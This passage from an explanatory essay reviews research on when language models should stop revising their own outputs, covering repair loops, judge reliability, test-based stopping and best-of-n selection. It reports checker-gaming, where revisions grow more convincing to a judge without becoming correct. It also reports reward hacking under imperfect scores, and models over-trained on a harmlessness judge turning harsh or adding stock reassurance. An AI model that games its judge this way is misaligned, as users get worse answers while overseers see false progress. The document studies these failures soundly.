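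| Round | Good outputs | Acceptance if false acceptances stay at 20% | Drifting false acceptance rate | Acceptance with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 74% | 20% | 74% |
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% | 80% | 80% |

The drift in the last two columns is checker-gaming. The rewritten outputs become more convincing but are not right more often, as happened with Zhou's trained answers. Wu and colleagues also name low discrimination as a cause, but under their formula, discrimination that is low and constant only flattens the acceptance curve, so chance variation can hide the fall.

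These acceptance rates apply when every output goes through every round. Many loops instead stop revising an output once the checker accepts it. The share accepted so far can then only grow, even if the checker's error rates never change, so a developer who tracks it will see apparent progress whatever happens to quality.

### A stopping rule and a fallback

If p is the probability that the current output is good, another repair has an expected gain of (1 − p)a and an expected loss of pb. The gain exceeds the loss when p is below a / (a + b), so this limit is also the stopping point. Wu and colleagues' rule is to repair an output while the estimate of p is below the limit and submit it otherwise.

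To estimate p, the checker judges each output eight times, and a program updates p using Bayes' rule. Suppose the checker errs on 20% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, and p is 60% before the votes. If five of the eight votes accept the output, p rises to 96%, which is above the limit of 75%, so the loop stops. If only three do, p falls to 9%. One repair would raise p to an expected 35%, so the loop continues.

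This calculation treats the eight votes as independent once the output's true quality is known. But all eight come from the same checker reading the same text, so they can share a mistake, as the members of a panel can, and the calculation will then overstate how certain the estimate is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may be correlated.

They estimate a and b from at most 300 repairs for which they know whether the output was right before and after. The rule therefore needs external labels, but only once, in advance. They estimate the checker's error rates without labels, by looking for two groups of outputs that receive clearly different numbers of votes.

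For cases where these estimates can't be trusted, they propose a fallback that keeps the best version so far. The program keeps the first draft unless a later version gets at least five more of the eight votes. It can never replace a draft with four or more votes, because no version can get more than eight. In practice, the fallback mostly leaves drafts alone, except those the checker nearly always rejects.

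### A repairer with the wrong problem

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics, programming and tool use, and measured the results with answer keys and by running tests. In most settings, a single small model wrote, judged and repaired the outputs. In the stress settings, they changed a number or a condition in the repairer's copy of the problem while the judge saw the original, so the repairer could write a competent solution to a different problem.

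One problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct, but it received only four of eight votes to accept. The repairer's copy of the problem had 17 minutes instead of 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40. The new answer received six of eight votes, even though the judge had the correct problem.

The table gives the share of correct final outputs. All rows except the last are school mathematics problems.

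| Setting | Discrimination | Limit a / (a + b) | No repair | Five fixed rounds | Stopping rule | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, intact problem | 0.39 | 95% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted problem | 0.46 | 29% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrupted problem | 0.23 | 0% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, corrupted problem | 0.18 | 2% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
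| Llama-3-8B, corrupted problem | 0.03 | 5% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tool calls | 0.07 | 19% | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's headline result comes from the second row, where the stopping rule beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 percentage points and used an average of 0.72 rounds per problem. But five rounds with a repairer that has the wrong problem is a very weak baseline. Compared with no repair, the rule gained 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to 4.8.

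A much simpler rule, which stops when more than half of the votes accept, reached 69.0% in the same setting. Requiring at least 85% of the votes to accept lowered the result to 56.2%, because the extra rejections sent more answers to a repairer that broke 79% of the correct ones.

When the problem was intact, five fixed rounds did better than the stopping rule and the fallback. The repairer fixed 42% of bad answers in the first round and broke only 2% of good ones, so stopping early mainly meant missing improvements. A developer who had measured those two rates could have chosen the five-round cap with some confidence.

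But the rates change from round to round. In the intact setting, extrapolating from the first-round rates gives 94% correct answers after five rounds, but the actual figure was 87.5%. By the fifth round, the repairer's success rate on bad answers had dropped to about 3%, probably because it had already fixed the easy mistakes. With the corrupted problem, the same calculation gives about 29% correct answers, but the actual share fell to 11.6%.

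Wu and colleagues also built a case in which accuracy rose and then fell. They cut the first drafts off at 256 tokens, so the first two repairs could finish them and raise the share of correct answers from 45% to 87%. From the third round on, they corrupted the repairer's copy of the problem, and the share fell to 12% by the sixth. The stopping rule ended at 69% because the change could not be predicted from rates measured in the first round. A cap of two rounds would have done better, but choosing it would have required knowing when the corruption would begin.

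### When the judge can hardly tell good from bad

The stopping rule failed badly with Llama-3-8B as the judge. It accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes carried almost no information about which answers were correct. The method for estimating its error rates without labels looks for two distinct groups of outputs, which didn't exist in this case. The method estimated a false rejection rate of 8%, when the true rate was 61%. Its estimate from 120 examples had been 27%, so the estimate became less accurate with more data.

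Before any votes, an answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If three of the eight votes accept it, the chance calculated from the true error rates is still 80%, and the rule should stop. With the estimated rates, the chance appears to be only 0.2%, so the answer goes to a repairer that breaks 94% of correct answers. The share of correct answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

The keep-best fallback prevented this and scored one point below no repair. Most of the protection came from its five-vote margin. Without the margin, when the program kept whichever version had the most votes, it scored 45 points lower, at about 34%. With a poor judge, choosing the highest-scoring of several versions makes it more likely that a good draft will be replaced by chance. Wu and colleagues chose the margin by comparing results across these same settings, so it may work slightly less well elsewhere.

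Poor discrimination does not always lead to collapse. The judge for single tool calls was nearly as weak, at 0.07, but the stopping rule lost only three points compared with no repair. With Mistral, the estimated false acceptance rate was 66 points too low, and correcting all the rates would have improved the final result by only 0.3 points. An error in the estimates matters when it changes whether the rule stops, which rarely happened in these two settings.

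A better judge does not improve the model's repairs either. On the competition problems in MATH-500, five fixed rounds of repair cut the share of correct answers from 79.8% to 15.0%, even though the checker was a reward model trained to assess mathematical reasoning. With a fixed number of rounds, even an accurate verdict from the checker can't end the loop early.

### Stopping with the answer key

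The stress settings give the repairer a corrupted problem, so they exaggerate how often ordinary revision does damage. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision did damage even when the problem was intact. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop ended as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

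| Model and questions | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key is used to select answers for revision, right answers are never revised, so b is zero and accuracy can't fall. Even a poor reviser then gains. The common-sense questions have five options each, so replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random guess among the remaining options, and guessing once more if that was wrong too, would have brought accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so its reviewing added very little over guessing.

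Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% on these questions after a single round, so the revision must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards other options, since wrong options often look relevant. GPT-4 kept more of its answers, but it started at 95.5% on mathematics and had few mistakes to fix.

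The wording of the review request also mattered. One version lowered GPT-4-Turbo's common-sense accuracy from 84.0% to 74.5% in the first round, and another lowered it only to 81.5%. None of the three versions raised it above the starting point. These models are now old, and Alexander's newer models mostly improved their research projects in revision. But Alexander's graders could see whether the code ran, so they had more evidence than a model has when it rereads its own answer.

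How much extra rounds appear to help depends on what they are compared with. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers to the mathematics problems reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. On a writing task with required words, Huang and colleagues found that an earlier study had stated the requirements more clearly in the feedback than in the first instruction. With a clear first instruction, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

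### Small code models and passed tests

Executed tests can do in practice what the answer key did in that experiment. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) ran programs that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote for the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. When a program failed, the same model or a second one saw the error message and rewrote the program. McAndrews compared stopping once a program passed with forcing three rounds on every program.

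| Generator and reviser | Solved at first | Solved by round three, stopping on a pass | Net change in each forced round | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Llama 3B | 69 | 99 | −6, −7, −22 | 62% |
| Llama 3B, Llama 3B | 76 | 93 | −7, −9, −13 | 43% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Llama 3B with a separate error analysis | 78 | 102 | −10, −14, −14 | 58% |
| Qwen coder 3B, Qwen coder 3B | 132 | 136 | −7, −10, 0 | 14% |

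In 11 of the 12 forced rounds, the revisers broke more working programs than they fixed failing ones, and in the other round the two numbers were equal. When the loop left working programs alone, the same revisers solved between 4 and 30 additional problems.

The figures fit the repair model well. In the first forced round of the top row, the reviser fixed 22 of the 95 failing programs and broke about 28 of the 69 working ones. Those rates give a limit of 36%, which is below the generator's starting 42%. The coder model in the last row broke a much smaller share of working programs, but it had 132 it could break and only 32 failing ones it could fix.

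Stopping on a pass looks so good partly because the same tests were used to stop the loop and to score the result, so no accepted program could count as wrong. A developer who has written only a few tests could stop on a program that passes them but fails in use. The figures in the table also come from single runs, although a separate comparison over five runs confirmed that revision with early stopping helps, raising the Llama model's average from 76.6 to 94.0 problems.

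The revisers' success depended heavily on the kind of error message. They fixed at least half of the failures caused by an undefined name, where the message identifies the fault, but at most 24% of those where the program ran and gave the wrong result. More rounds would not help much with wrong results, because the message shows only that the answer is wrong, not why.

### A judge that ends the loop

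Often an agent's program can't be safely tested by running it, because an agent that books a hotel or sends a message may get only one attempt. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) has a language model check such programs before they run. The model first writes a rubric from the user's request and the available tools' documentation. It then scores the program from 1 to 10, and the generator revises it. The loop stops at a score of 10, after too many rounds without improvement, or after five rounds in total, and the highest-scoring version runs.

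About 90% of tasks reached the top score within two rounds, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first revision. Averaged over seven models, 86% of the programs produced the right result after revision, compared with 62% without it. Revision with free-form comments reached only 64%, so the specific checks in the rubric accounted for most of the gain. A judge gave the signal to stop, but LeVine and colleagues measured success by running the programs and comparing the results with known answers.

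The judge also beat the 74% reached by a loop that ran the code and revised it after errors. Many faulty programs passed the wrong information from one tool to the next but still ran without an error message, so nothing triggered another revision. Running the code gives a strong signal of when to stop if the run includes tests of the result, but a much weaker one if it shows only that the code didn't crash.

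For this method to stop correctly, only the top score has to be reliable. With Gemma-4-26B, the middle scores were a poor guide to success, but 87% of the programs that scored 10 were correct. The loop accepted the other 13% even though they were wrong.

The judge and the generator were normally the same model. When LeVine and colleagues paired a GPT-4.1 generator with a Claude judge, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% for GPT-4.1 alone. They ran only three trials of the mixed pair, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. But the result gives little reason to expect much from switching to a judge from another model family when the rubric already specifies what to check.

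The rubric can also make the method fail. LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the tool documentation with wrong ones and repeated the test with GPT-4o. Without revision, 60.0% of programs still worked, but with revision only 42.1% did, because the judge marked correct calls as faulty and the generator rewrote them to match the documentation. The loop then stopped, since the incorrect calls met the rubric. When up to three quarters of each tool description was cut instead, revision still raised success by about 20 points, because the judge had less to check but no false information to check against.

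### When another round only costs money

If the score is trustworthy, keeping the best version changes the problem of when to stop. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three commercial models improve the efficiency of their own programs for ten rounds. Programs that failed their tests scored zero, and the rest were scored on running time and memory use. The system kept the best program so far, so the measured quality could not fall.

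Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. Hammar and colleagues prove that, when gains shrink as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score passes a threshold that is the same in every round. At the threshold, the value of the expected gain from one more round equals the cost of that round. If a perfect score is worth $1 and a round costs 1 cent, the loop should continue as long as the expected gain from another round is more than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

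On 50 new problems, this policy gave the best balance of quality and cost for all three models, at every weight the researchers gave to quality. The best fixed number of rounds changed with that weight, because a user who cares more about quality should run more rounds. If rounds cost nothing, the policy would stop before the tenth only at a perfect score. In the situation Wu and colleagues studied, by contrast, an extra round could do serious damage even if it cost nothing.

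In this experiment, the executed programs stopped getting much faster after three or four rounds. In the tool-use experiment, the judge had no objections left after two. Because these results measure different things, they are not competing estimates of a safe limit.

### A gamed judge also decides when to stop

Keep-best offers much less protection when the score comes from the same judge that guides the revisions. In the headache example, the critic's score rose in every round, so a program that kept the highest-scoring version would return the last and least useful one. A limit of one round would have kept the doses and the line about liver disease, but nobody could have chosen that limit from the scores.

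The more elaborate stopping rule has the same weakness. Suppose the checker's false acceptance rate has drifted from 20% to 80%, but the program still uses the old figure. A bad answer will now typically get six of the eight votes. If the program started from a 60% chance that the answer was good, it will now calculate a 99.7% chance and stop. More votes would raise that figure further. The developer has to measure the checker's error rates again on revised outputs, because the rates for first drafts no longer apply.

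A single score can rise while one of the qualities it measures gets worse. Bai and colleagues also scored their four revisions with a model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness preferences, and this combined score rose with each revision even though helpfulness fell. A developer who waited for it to peak would have run all four rounds. Whether the extra revisions "fixed" or "broke" a reply depends on which of the two qualities a user needed, but the repair model allows only one definition of a good output.

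Bai and colleagues also noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In their larger models, asking for a revision without a critique produced nearly the same harmlessness scores as asking for a critique first. Later in the project, they trained models by reinforcement learning on a language model's judgements of harmlessness. Models trained for too long became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts.

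### Choosing a limit for selection and training

Revision normally replaces the old version, while best-of-n selection keeps every candidate. Selection therefore can't damage a good draft, but if n is high enough, it can still pass over that draft for one the checker overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality. It also proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the value of n, or of similar settings, at which true quality peaks. In the paper's experiments, choosing the setting this way clearly improved on ordinary best-of-n.

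As Wahi's toy example showed, a developer can't find the best n from the checker's own scores. With true ratings for 100 candidates, however, the developer can calculate what best-of-n would return on average for every n up to 100, without running each search separately. The ratings have to come from an external anchor, but the developer needs them only while choosing n. The developer should check the choice again if the generator or checker changes, because either change can shift the best n.

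In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop training, which guarantees that the true reward will not fall. They worked with small artificial environments, such as a grid with rewards on some squares, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3% of their experiments, training on an imperfect reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

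Their rule treats each reward as a direction in a space of possible behaviours. If the angle between the training reward and the true reward is at most 30°, any change in behaviour less than 60° from the training reward's direction also increases the true reward. Early in training, the changes stay close to that direction. As the system reaches the limits of what it can do in the environment, the angle grows, and the rule stops training before it reaches 60°.

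To use the rule, a developer needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. Setting that limit takes some knowledge of the true reward, but the rule doesn't need ratings during training like those from a held-out panel. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time and gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. It has to stop training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even though the actual true reward never fell in about four out of five experiments.
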